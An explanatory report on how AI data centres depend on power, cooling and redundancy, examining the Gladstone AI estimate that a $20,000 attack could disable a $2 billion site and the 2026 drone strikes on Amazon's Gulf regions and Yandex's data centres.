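# Cheap physical attacks on AI data centres and the defences against them

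## How an AI data centre stays running

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings housing the computers that companies use to develop artificial intelligence models and run them for users. The computers need uninterrupted electricity, cooling, and fast links to one another and to the outside world. Operators have planned for accidental failures in these systems for decades, but deliberate damage is a newer worry. In April 2025 a report by the firm Gladstone AI quoted a former special forces operator who thought that an attack costing under $20,000 could disable a $2 billion AI site for six months or more. In 2026 first Iran and then Ukraine hit data centres with drones, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The harm from such an attack depends on how the site works and what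 spare equipment it has.

### Electricity, cooling and network links

The computing happens in servers, which stand in racks about the size of a large refrigerator. AI servers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Servers use around 60 per cent of a modern data centre's electricity on average, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* (2025). Data storage uses about 5 per cent and network equipment up to 5 per cent. Cooling uses from about 7 per cent at efficient large sites to over 30 per cent at less efficient ones.

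Electricity arrives from the public grid at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, switchgear directs the current around the site, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) passes it on to the racks, where converters lower the voltage again to the fraction of a volt that a chip needs. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the losses as 2 to 3 per cent in distribution, 2 to 4 in the UPS, 4 to 6 in the rack's power supply and 8 to 12 on the circuit board. Compounded, these losses take 15 to 23 per cent of the electricity bound for the chips. All of the lost electricity turns into heat, as does the electricity the chips consume.

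The UPS is also the first line of backup. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes it as a converter from alternating to direct current, a battery, and a converter back again. When the grid fails, the battery supplies the racks until the backup generators, usually diesel engines, are running. *Data Center Power*, a guide from the engineers' professional body IEEE, puts the generators' start-up time at 10 to 30 seconds, and the minimum fuel supply at 12 to 72 hours, depending on the site's design and contracts. Mughees and colleagues report that in July 2024, after a grid fault in Northern Virginia, data centres there moved about 1.5 gigawatts (1.5 billion watts) of demand to their own backup systems.

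In an ordinary data centre, fans pull cool air across the servers, and the building's cooling plant removes the heat from that air before recirculating it or releasing it outdoors. Once a rack draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, air cooling alone would need impractical volumes of air, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), so AI sites increasingly use liquid. In the direct-to-chip systems that Data Center Frontier's *Tech Explainer* describes, cold plates sit on the hottest components and carry the heat away before it reaches the room. Pumps circulate the coolant, and chillers and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Chips give off heat for as long as they run, so operators install spare cooling units, as well as spare generators, to keep cooling going when a unit is being serviced or breaks down.

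Short, very fast network links connect the chips inside a data centre, and fibre-optic lines connect the site to its users and to other data centres.

### N+1 and 2N

Engineers call capacity beyond what normal operation needs redundancy. They count it from N, the number of units that the full load requires.

If a site needs 12 megawatts and each generator supplies 3, it needs four generators, so N is four. An N+1 design has five, so the site still has 12 megawatts when any one of them fails or is out for maintenance. If two are out, the site has 9 megawatts and must shut down a quarter of its load.

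A 2N design has a complete second set of equipment. If a hall needs three cooling units, its owner installs six, in two groups of three, so the hall can lose a whole group and still have enough cooling. In these examples, N+1 requires 25 per cent more generators, while 2N doubles the number of cooling units. TechTarget, a technology publisher, notes that cost is a reason to prefer N+1 even to N+2, which has two spare units.

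Both designs are meant to remove single points of failure, which are parts whose loss alone would stop the whole service. They work best when units fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several units at once, and it can disable the spares along with the units they were meant to replace.

### How AI sites differ from ordinary cloud sites

A conventional cloud data centre runs many unrelated programs for many customers. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) compares such sites with two kinds of AI site. Training sites make new models, using chips that process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Serving sites run finished models to answer users' requests, a process called inference.

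| | Ordinary cloud | AI training | AI serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand per site | Up to 100 MW | Hundreds of MW to 10 GW | Hundreds of MW |
| Servers per site | Tens of thousands | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Tens of thousands |
| Number of sites | Hundreds | A few dozen | Hundreds |
| Demand over time | Smooth, follows users' day | Scheduled start, then fast swings | Smooth, follows users' day |

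The 10-gigawatt figure comes from projections. The largest site in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a list from the AI research group Epoch AI, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing power capacity in November 2026. That is more than the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 megawatts. The largest planned site should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI estimates these capacities from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

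Each rack at an AI site also draws more power. Traditional racks use 7 to 10 kilowatts and AI racks 30 to 100, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). Mughees and colleagues give 190 to 230 kilowatts for a rack of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, as much as about 20 to 30 traditional racks. By 2027, a single rack could have the peak demand of 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026).

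The way training works matters more for resilience than size and density do. One training job can occupy thousands of chips for several days to several months. Meta's Llama 3 405B, for example, used 16,000 GPUs. Each chip processes a slice of the data, then exchanges results with the others, and all of them update the model together. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if one part is slow, the other chips sit idle until it catches up. These pauses also change how much electricity the site draws. Mughees and colleagues describe facilities falling from nearly full power towards 20 to 25 per cent of it within seconds, then climbing back as fast. Batteries now also smooth these swings.

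Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the half-trained model, so a job that stops can resume from the latest checkpoint instead of starting again. If a run on 16,000 chips saves one every hour, a stop just before the next save wastes almost 16,000 chip-hours. That is expensive, but it is a small part of a run lasting months.

Ordinary cloud services have a different safeguard, called failover. A cloud company divides its data centres into geographical regions, and each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power. When one zone fails, software moves its work to another. Andy Lawrence of the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centre reliability, doubts that training can work this way. In *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, Lawrence (2026) writes that spreading the risk over several sites is "a non-starter"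 because current models need such rapid exchange between chips.

Microsoft has joined AI sites in different US states with dedicated fibre so that they can train one model together. It says it did this because one place no longer offers enough land and power. Two sites that share a job work as one larger computer, and they give protection only if either can carry on without the other. Microsoft's account is therefore consistent with Lawrence's point about spare sites, although it is no longer safe to assume that a frontier model depends on one building. It is also unsafe to assume that a building serves only one model. Epoch AI cautions that a large site may run many jobs at once, and some facilities combine AI with everyday cloud services.

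A training run can wait for an hour, with some loss, but a chatbot user expects an answer right away. Mughees and colleagues treat serving such requests as work that an operator generally can neither defer nor interrupt. However, each request is separate, so a second site with the same model and enough free chips could answer it. Lawrence thinks that the price of AI hardware, and the growing need to tailor it, will make operators reluctant to keep many chips free for this. The IEA, quoted in the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in*, finds that the balance of AI's energy use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference", which is another term for serving.

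Operators agree that serving AI models needs strong backup but disagree about how much training needs. Some large training sites were built quickly with relatively little redundancy, but Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, see a more recent trend towards designs that allow maintenance without a shutdown. Lawrence puts full backup power for a site of more than 100 megawatts at tens of millions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a typical AI site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A 100-megawatt site would therefore cost $4.4 billion, and backup power would add something like one per cent, which favours the trend towards more redundancy.

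### Interruptions, long outages, destroyed equipment and lost data

Reports that an attack or accident "took out" a data centre can describe very different events. An outage is any period when the site cannot provide its normal service, whether or not there is physical damage. Recovery time is the time from the start of the outage until service returns, at the same site or elsewhere.

An interruption of seconds or minutes may leave every machine intact. Donnellan and colleagues point out that recovery can still take much longer than the interruption, because systems have to restart and bring their data back into agreement. A training job has to resume from its last checkpoint.

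A long outage lasts days or months, and its main cost may be idle equipment. In early 2024 Applied Digital, which then served cryptocurrency miners, had long outages at sites without redundant power. Lawrence puts the lost production at more than $60 million.

Destroying equipment does not always cause an outage. A site with N+1 generators that loses one has to pay for repairs and goes without a spare for a while, but its users notice nothing. When the loss stops service, recovery may depend on lead time, the wait between ordering equipment and receiving it. Some owners find replacements harder to obtain than to pay for. Martin notes that the supercomputers at the Russian sites that Ukraine struck use American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

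The length of an outage does not determine how much data is lost, so planners set a separate target for each, as TechTarget's *RPO vs. RTO* explains. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable downtime, and the recovery point objective is the most data loss an organisation will accept, measured in time. A firm that copies its records every night might be working again within ten minutes and still lose a day's transactions. In September 2026, six months after Iranian drones struck its data centres in the Gulf, Amazon's cloud business reported that it could not restore data customers had kept only at two of the facilities. It said most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or copies. A company training a model can take the same precaution by keeping a recent checkpoint at another site.

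The Uptime Institute grades outages from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe) by their consequences for finances, safety, customers and reputation. Neither duration nor physical damage determines the grade by itself. A short failure in a payment system could rank above a day-long outage at a training site whose customers never notice.

### What an attack costs and what its victims lose

The cost of an attack is what the attacker spends, and the loss is what the owner, its customers and everyone else who relied on the site suffer afterwards. The two can differ greatly, and the price of the site is a poor estimate of the loss. In the earlier example of a site with 100 megawatts of server power and $3 billion of computing hardware, a six-month outage would waste about $300 million of the hardware's value even if every chip survived, assuming a useful life of five years. Destroying all the hardware would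 cause a loss ten times as large. If an attack only forces the site onto its generators for an afternoon, the owner loses little more than the price of fuel and repairs.

Some of the loss falls on people other than the owner. Lawrence notes that the failure of a central cloud service can disrupt thousands of other companies' applications. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that private firms are likely to spend too little on protection against computer break-ins because they do not bear all of the harm to society, including harm to national security. The same reasoning applies to physical damage.

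A private group that attacks a data centre has to pay for everything itself, keep its preparations secret and risk prison. A state can use weapons, staff and intelligence it has already paid for, so the price of what it uses in one attack covers only a small part of what made the attack possible. The prospect of a response probably restrains a state more than the price does. According to Martin, Ukraine struck Russian data centres in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. Companies also treat the two kinds of attacker differently. When somebody broke into OpenAI's systems in 2023, for example, the company did not notify the authorities, because it judged that the intruder had acted alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

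## The $20,000 estimate and where it comes from

The $20,000 estimate comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). This 62-page report is about how the United States could run a secure national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at every task. Only two or three pages deal with physical attacks on data centres. Most of the rest covers spying, foreign suppliers, staff vetting, control of the AI itself and the chain of command.

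The authors, brothers named Harris, founded Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the State Department commissioned an earlier report on AI risks from the four-person firm in November 2022. A firm that sells such advice benefits when officials worry about AI security, which is a good reason to examine how the brothers reached their figures but does not make the figures wrong.

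### The interviews and the site visit

The Harrises spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers, constitutional lawyers and executives of companies that design and build data centres. They do not say how many of them discussed physical attacks. The estimate rests on two people: a special forces operator and the security lead of a data centre.

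The Harrises visited that data centre in November 2024 with a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. It housed AI computers for a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. The operators asked what the authors call "weird questions", such as which construction company had built the site. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris recalled that one operator wandered around asking what would happen if somebody did this or that, then said that one or two cheap operations could stop the whole place.

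In one passage the authors mention visits to data centres, but they describe only this one. Billy Perrigo's *TIME* article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, also mentions only one visit. The authors later spoke to people in charge of security at AI data centres that hyperscalers own and run.

### How the figures vary

The operator put the cost of a strike that would destroy a key component at "under 20k" if the attacker had all the necessary parts. It is unclear whether the $20,000 includes the price of those parts. The Harrises then asked the security lead how long it would take to get the facility back online. "A year? Six months at least," he replied.

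The authors conclude from these two answers that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for over six months. They do not explain why the top of their range is 50% higher than the operator's limit. A footnote describes another possible attack, with a budget of under $30,000, on a site worth more than $2 billion. The authors redacted the methods and components because people involved asked them to.

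The figures changed again when *TIME* reported them and when the authors retold the story.

| Source | Cost of attack | Value of site | Time out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and security lead | Under $20,000 | Not given | Six months to a year |
| Authors' summary | $20,000 to $30,000 | $2 billion | Over six months |
| Authors' footnote on another attack | Under $30,000 | Over $2 billion | Not given |
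| Perrigo | "As little as $20,000" | $2 billion | Six months to a year |
| The Cognitive Revolution | "$30" in the transcript, probably $30,000 | $10 billion | About a year |

Perrigo's wording changes the meaning slightly. The operator gave $20,000 as the most the strike would cost, but "as little as" makes it the least. The written report is a better guide than the podcast, where the figures came up in unscripted conversation. The report is mainly about foreign states, but Edouard Harris, one of its authors, said on the podcast that "a smart person with a bit of time and money" could carry out such an attack.

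### Cheap additions and expert testing

The Harrises call the weakness "easily fixed". One operator told them that simple, cheap additions to a site would block the lowest-cost variants of the attack. The $20,000 estimate therefore applies to a site without those additions. Attacking a site that had them would require a more expensive variant, for which the Harrises give no price.

Edouard Harris was more pessimistic in *TIME*, telling Perrigo that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the level of security required. The two statements are compatible if the one in *TIME* is about a higher level of protection. A few additions may stop the cheapest sabotage, but keeping a determined state from stealing AI models can depend on chip design and even on the distance between the computers and the walls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)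 also found that security features are simpler and cheaper to build in from the start, and that some can't be added later.

For new sites, Harris and Harris recommend coordinating with the US government at the design stage to bring in people with experience of state sabotage operations. These people would join red teams, which an owner authorises to test its defences by acting as attackers would, and help run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined attack.

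The authors also want government support for experimental designs. A prototype could be as small as a single GPU or a group of eight, so that a red team could find its flaws before anyone built a larger version. They expect some or all prototypes to fall short of full security. Since no site can be impenetrable, they aim to make attacks traceable so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate.

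This advice doesn't depend on the $20,000 estimate being right. A red team would be just as useful at a site where the cheapest effective attack cost $200,000, and it would also provide the test that the estimate lacks.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

The estimate's main strength is that each half comes from someone who knew the subject. The operator had experience of front-line operations, and the security lead knew the site. Unless he wanted a bigger budget, the security lead also had little reason to exaggerate how badly his site would fare.

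Still, his answer sounds like a guess made on the spot. Repair time depends heavily on how soon suppliers can deliver, and a head of security may not deal with suppliers. The authors support his answer by pointing out that many critical components are on back-order for several years. They also expect China, which makes many of these components, to delay deliveries if it wants to slow American AI projects. But they concede that special government powers could shorten the wait considerably. Six months could therefore be too long or too short.

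Much also depends on the site's redundancy. To stop everything, a strike would have to hit a single point of failure or disable the spares as well. The security lead evidently thought this strike would stop the site, since he answered a question about getting it back online. But the authors give no details of the site's spare capacity and do not say whether part of the site could have kept running.

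One visit cannot show how common the weakness is. The authors write that security practices vary widely between AI data centres and that no consistent framework exists. Yet Edouard Harris said on the podcast that the vulnerabilities were "universal, basically, across data centers today". The authors also told Perrigo that the most advanced sites then under construction, including those of OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable to the same attacks. Their conversations with security staff elsewhere may have given them grounds for this, but they do not report what the staff said about the weakness.

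Jeremie Harris was more careful, telling The Cognitive Revolution that the brothers were "under no illusions that we have the right answer across the board". He added that the shock of a couple of individual findings had helped shape their strategic picture. That is understandable, but it gives a lot of weight to a few striking cases.

The paper describes no trial of the attack. The $20,000 is the price of a single attempt that works, and it doesn't account for the chance that the attempt fails or that the police arrest the attacker first. If one attempt in ten succeeded, an attacker would spend $200,000 on average for each success, and some of the people involved would probably go to prison. A failed attempt could also prompt other sites to improve their defences. The price doesn't account for the operator's skill either, and a beginner may fail at a task that is simple for someone with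 years of government training.

The authors told Perrigo that they had learned of an attempted attack on a similar data centre that would have put it offline for months if it had succeeded. If this is true, somebody thought such an attack worth trying. The authors named neither the site nor the attackers, so outsiders cannot check the story.

Nobody has a reliable count of attempts and successes, which would be much more useful than one anecdote. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that companies rarely disclose physical intrusions at data centres because no rule obliges them to.

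### Responses from operators and outside experts

Most of the public responses were about theft. OpenAI, responding to a former researcher's account of ways to steal its models, told *TIME* that the claims about its security "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that Chinese attackers have a large advantage over American AI firms. He cited criminal gangs that had hacked the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House did not reply to *TIME*, although the authors say the unredacted report had circulated there.

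The industry was no more forthcoming a year later, when a reporter asked about data centre security in general. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, did not respond, and Amazon's cloud business declined to comment. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about security whether or not the estimate is right, so their silence is not evidence for or against it.

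Brian Levine, a former cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centres can do very little to protect themselves against a bomb dropped by an F-16. The Harrises' operators were worried about far cheaper attacks. If they are right about the simple additions, owners can do the most about the cheapest attacks.

Other researchers share the general concern but have not tested the figure. IAPS drew on 21 experts and concluded that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states, but the neglected techniques it lists are for spying on a site, tampering with its equipment before installation or stealing its models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda published a month after the Harrises' report, lists protection against sabotage by states as an open question. This fits the Harrises' complaint that a widely cited 2024 study covered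 the theft of AI models but left out attacks meant to disable the computers.

Press coverage did not provide an independent check. OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks*, a page from a database of AI incidents, lists five articles from 22 April 2025, most of them copies of Perrigo's. The page's AI-generated labels are inconsistent, with the same story labelled an "incident" on Yahoo but only a "hazard" in *TIME*.

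Edouard Harris said on the podcast that one reason to publish was to let specialists point out mistakes. Specialists will find that hard while the method is secret, and people disagree about how much anyone should publish about such a weakness.

### What six idle months would cost

Dividing $2 billion by $20,000 gives a ratio of 100,000 to 1, but this assumes the site is destroyed. The security lead expected it to be working again within about a year, and the owner would lose the use of it until then.

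Spread evenly over five years, as in the earlier example of idle hardware, the site's $2 billion comes to $400 million a year, so six idle months cost $200 million. That is 10,000 times the price of the attack. Other assumptions give different results:

| Case | Loss | Loss per dollar spent on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Site destroyed | $2 billion | $100,000 |
| Site idle for a year | $400 million | $20,000 |
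| Site idle for six months | $200 million | $10,000 |
| Site idle for six months, attack costs $30,000 | $200 million | About $6,700 |
| Site idle for two weeks | About $15 million | About $770 |

A five-year life is more realistic for the chips than for the building, which should last much longer. The paper does not say what the $2 billion includes. By Epoch AI's figures for typical costs, a $2 billion site would have about 45 megawatts of server power and $1.4 billion of computing hardware. Counting only the hardware lowers the estimated loss over six idle months to about $136 million.

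An outage also costs more at a newer site, because chips are worth most when they are new. If the value of the site's work fell by 30 per cent a year, six months offline would cost about $360 million in the first year and less than $90 million in the fifth.

The calculation leaves out repair costs and any revenue beyond the value of the idle equipment. It also omits reputational damage, regulatory penalties and lost customers, which Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, counts among the costs of an outage. Lee reports that a five-hour outage in 2021 cost Amazon's cloud business $34 million in revenue, or $6.8 million an hour. The site in the calculation loses about $46,000 an hour. The comparison is loose because Amazon's outage affected a cloud region with many customers, but it suggests that lost revenue can far exceed the value of idle equipment.

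Other omitted factors would reduce the owner's loss. An idle site uses less electricity. The owner may be able to move work or chips to another site, and may get part of the building running before the rest. Insurance could also shift some of the loss to the insurer.

The Harrises worry more about lost time than lost money. They fear that a cheap attack during a race with China could set an American project back by months or years. The delay would depend on whether the project could continue elsewhere, which a share of the site's purchase price does not measure.

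The attacker does not collect the $200 million, so the ratio is not a return on investment and matters mainly to someone who wants to do harm. An owner deciding how much to spend on protection would also need to know how likely an attack is.

The $20,000 is the least important number in the calculation. If the attack cost ten times as much, the loss would still be 1,000 times the cost, and many attackers could still afford it. Cutting the repair time from six months to two weeks would remove more than 90% of the loss, and with enough redundancy the site might keep running. Repair times after wartime strikes are therefore a better check on the estimate than the attacker's budget.

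## What wartime strikes on data centres did

In 2026 two large companies had to repair data centres after drone strikes. Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud business in the Gulf in March, and Ukrainian drones hit the Russian internet company Yandex in October. The main evidence is the companies' own notices, which describe the affected services in detail but contain very little about the damaged equipment.

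### Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain

Amazon Web Services has 39 cloud regions, three of them in the Middle East, according to Fortune (2026). Each region has at least three availability zones, which are some distance apart. Amazon numbers its zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) from 1 to 3.

The first strike, on the afternoon of 1 March in the opening days of the Iran war, started a fire at a data centre in zone 2. Amazon Web Services (2026) at first told customers only about a "localized power issue". About five hours later, it wrote on its status page that objects had struck the building. Firefighters had cut both the mains power and the supply from the backup generators, so the site had no electricity whether or not the fire had reached the generators. Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

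For about 17 hours the rest of the region kept working fairly well. Customers who ran their applications in several zones were unaffected. Amazon's main storage service, S3, also worked normally, because Amazon had designed it to survive the loss of a whole zone. Many customers who had relied on zone 2 alone tried to start replacement servers in the other two zones, and demand was so high that some had to wait or accept a different type of machine. For several hours, faults in the networking software also made it hard to give the new servers internet addresses.

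The next morning zone 3 lost power too. Amazon logged the new faults in the UAE and the first ones in Bahrain three minutes apart. With two of the three UAE zones down, nobody could start a new server anywhere in the UAE region. Many attempts to save or fetch data in S3 failed, and so did parts of the website customers use to manage their servers. Servers already running in zone 1 kept running.

TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how the loss of zones 2 and 3 caused recovery plans that relied on moving work between zones to fail. A customer could have followed the usual advice to spread its work over two zones and still gone offline if it had chosen those two.

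Early on 3 March, Gulf time, Amazon Web Services confirmed that drones had caused the damage. They had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment. The strikes had damaged buildings and power supplies, and firefighting had caused water damage at some sites. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that cooling systems also failed. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* cites internal reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers and that the damage reached others.

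While the buildings were still closed, engineers altered S3 to run on the remaining working equipment. By 3 March, customers could save new files and read them back, but reliable access to older files depended on repairing the damaged sites.

### How the repair forecast grew

Amazon's forecasts lengthened as the extent of the damage became clear.

| Date in 2026 | Amazon's forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery "multiple hours away" |
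| 2 March | At least a day |
| 3 March | "Prolonged" recovery |
| 30 April | Several months, in both regions |
| 15 September | No date; next update on the UAE "in the coming months", on Bahrain in early 2027 |

The first forecast would have been reasonable for a simple power failure. Later forecasts had to allow for repairs to the buildings, cooling and electrical systems, for talks with local authorities, and for checks that staff could work safely. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, Amazon Web Services still listed over 100 services as disrupted in the UAE, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models.

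Further attacks explain some of the delay. Amazon confirmed on 23 March that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region, according to eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations* (2026). In early April Bahrain's Interior Ministry announced a fire at an unnamed company's premises after an Iranian attack. The *Financial Times* identified the company as Amazon's cloud business, according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*.

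By 3 April Amazon was telling staff that zones in both countries were "hard down" and would stay unavailable for an extended period. *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that the company also advised employees to give the two regions lower priority. The length of the outage therefore partly reflects a business decision, since Amazon had less reason to restore service quickly once most customers had moved elsewhere.

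Tom's Hardware adds that an uneasy truce made it risky to begin repairs in the spring, and that a chip shortage could delay replacements. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets if fighting resumed, according to Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The threat of another attack gives owners little reason to install new servers in the burned buildings.

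### Which data Amazon lost

On 15 September Amazon Web Services announced that it could not restore some of its customers' data. In the UAE this meant data that customers had kept only in zone 2. The company was still trying to recover data and other resources in zones 1 and 3. In Bahrain the loss covered everything that customers had kept only in that region. The damage there had spread over more than one zone and "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". (AZ stands for availability zone.)

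Martin's article puts the loss at two facilities, but Amazon's wording is broader and covers the whole Bahrain region. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, follows Amazon more closely. Tom's Hardware described the sites in both countries as partly working in the spring, but Amazon's notice of 30 April listed the Bahrain region as unavailable and only the UAE as partly usable.

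In March, Amazon described zone 1 in the UAE as working normally, apart from some services that depended on the other zones. In September, it counted zone 1 among the affected zones, without explaining what had changed.

Most customers had moved to other regions by then. Amazon began advising those in Bahrain to leave the region when the first zone failed in March, and most did so before the loss of a second zone closed it in April. Tech Newsday names Careem, a Dubai-based ride-hailing and delivery company, among the organisations that moved quickly.

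Other customers had waited too long to move their data or had nowhere to move it. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a notice to companies that keep databases on Amazon's cloud, warned on 3 September that databases in Bahrain could neither run nor move to another region. Customers could not recover data that existed only there. Amazon had suggested regions in the United States, Europe and Asia, but reminded customers to consider rules about where they may keep their data. A customer legally required to store records in Bahrain may have had no permitted copy abroad.

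### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres in late September 2026, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). The strikes also hit equipment belonging to two large telecoms companies, Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. A strike on 23 September disrupted fixed-line internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. The Russian government claimed that Ukraine's armed forces were using the data centres.

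The household figure measures lost connections, which can result from damage to telecoms equipment as well as to data centres. It is therefore weak evidence of how badly the strikes damaged the data centres or how long repairs took. President Volodymyr Zelensky described Ukraine's later strikes on Yandex as retaliation for the attacks. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters after the strikes began.

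### Three strikes on Yandex

Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centres in four days. Yandex provides search, email, maps, taxis, food delivery and payments, and it rents computing capacity to other organisations. Its cloud business had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026.

The first strike, on 8 October, caused a fire at a site in the Ryazan region and shut it down. On 9 October a second strike knocked out several modules of a site in Kaluga, but the rest survived. The strike on 11 October closed a third site, in the Vladimir region. Antoniuk puts the three sites' combined capacity at about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of the capacity of the largest AI site on Epoch AI's list.

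The two sites that closed housed all three of the supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models. Together the machines can perform 50.36 petaflops, or about 50 million billion calculations a second, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Yandex did not disclose in the days after the attacks whether the supercomputers were damaged, but even intact machines could not have trained models while their buildings were shut.

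Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the strikes to set back Russian AI but to have minimal effect on the global race, in which Russia is already far behind. The supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, a design from 2020. The size of the setback depends mostly on whether those chips survived. Yandex needs a building with power and cooling in either case, but if the chips burned, it also has to find replacements despite American export restrictions.

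### The effect on daily life

The failures quickly spread beyond Yandex's own apps. Its cloud customers included banks, shops, news organisations and other online services. Meduza (2026) lists problems with a café chain's app, the website of St Petersburg's Pulkovo airport and services that people with diabetes use for continuous glucose monitoring. Some Yandex Pay users could not access their money, and one complained of having none for food. Yandex told them their money was safe but could not say when everything would work again.

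Taxi drivers and couriers could not withdraw their earnings, according to The Insider. Two Russian government systems, one for veterinary oversight and one for tracing pesticides, went into emergency mode. The agency responsible for them blamed a power outage in the Vladimir region. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through Yandex, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

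Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* (2026) attributes the scale of the disruption to too many Russian companies depending on Yandex, and to Yandex not having designed its data centres with drone attacks in mind. Yandex had practised shutting down one site and moving its work to the other five, but it lost two sites and part of a third.

Yandex's cloud business went into emergency mode after the third strike. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took this to mean that Yandex had run out of spare capacity. The company told customers to arrange backup capacity with other providers and reached agreements with three competitors to speed up the transfers.

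### Yandex's recovery

Some consumer services came back within days. By 11 October Yandex was gradually restoring search, maps, taxis and email, although some functions remained limited. Cloud customers waited longer, and that day only part of the cloud's computing capacity was available, some databases were still failing, and Yandex was restricting requests for more capacity.

A source in the IT industry told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, The Insider reported. Other people in the market thought it would be nearly impossible to buy a large number of servers before the end of 2026. Yandex gave no date for replacing the lost equipment.

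The six-month figure is the upper end of one anonymous source's estimate, made within days of the strikes, when Yandex had not announced how much it needed to replace. It also covers only delivery of the new machines. Staff have to repair the buildings and then install and test the machines, although they can do some of the repairs while they wait.

On 10 November, a month after the last strike, Yandex announced that it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data. The rest was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Yandex blamed critical equipment damage and some customers' failure to keep external backups. Customers who had turned on Yandex's automated backups lost no data.

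These percentages measure data, so they do not show how many of the 64,000 customers lost something. A small firm could have lost all its records if they fell within the 3%. The percentages also do not show how much of the closed sites was working again, because Yandex could restore data from a usable copy elsewhere without repairing the building that had held the original.

### Fire, water and repeated strikes

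The companies differ in size and circumstances, but the sequence of events was similar.

| | Amazon, UAE | Amazon, Bahrain | Yandex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early losses | Two of three zones within a day | One zone in March, a second in April | Two of six sites closed and one partly damaged within four days |
| Later state of service | Unreliable on 30 April | Unavailable on 30 April | Key features restored, but not all services |
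| Permanent data loss | Data held only in zone 2 | Data held only in that region | About 3% of affected cloud data |

Fires broke out at both companies' sites. At Amazon's, firefighting did further harm because water damaged equipment and the power had to stay off. Water and power loss can also disable spare units in the same building, a common-cause failure that can follow an accidental fire too.

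Both companies had prepared to lose one part of their network, but they lost more than one. Storage in the UAE kept working after the first strike and failed after the second. The Bahrain region ran in a weakened state until a second zone went down. Yandex's cloud entered emergency mode after the third strike.

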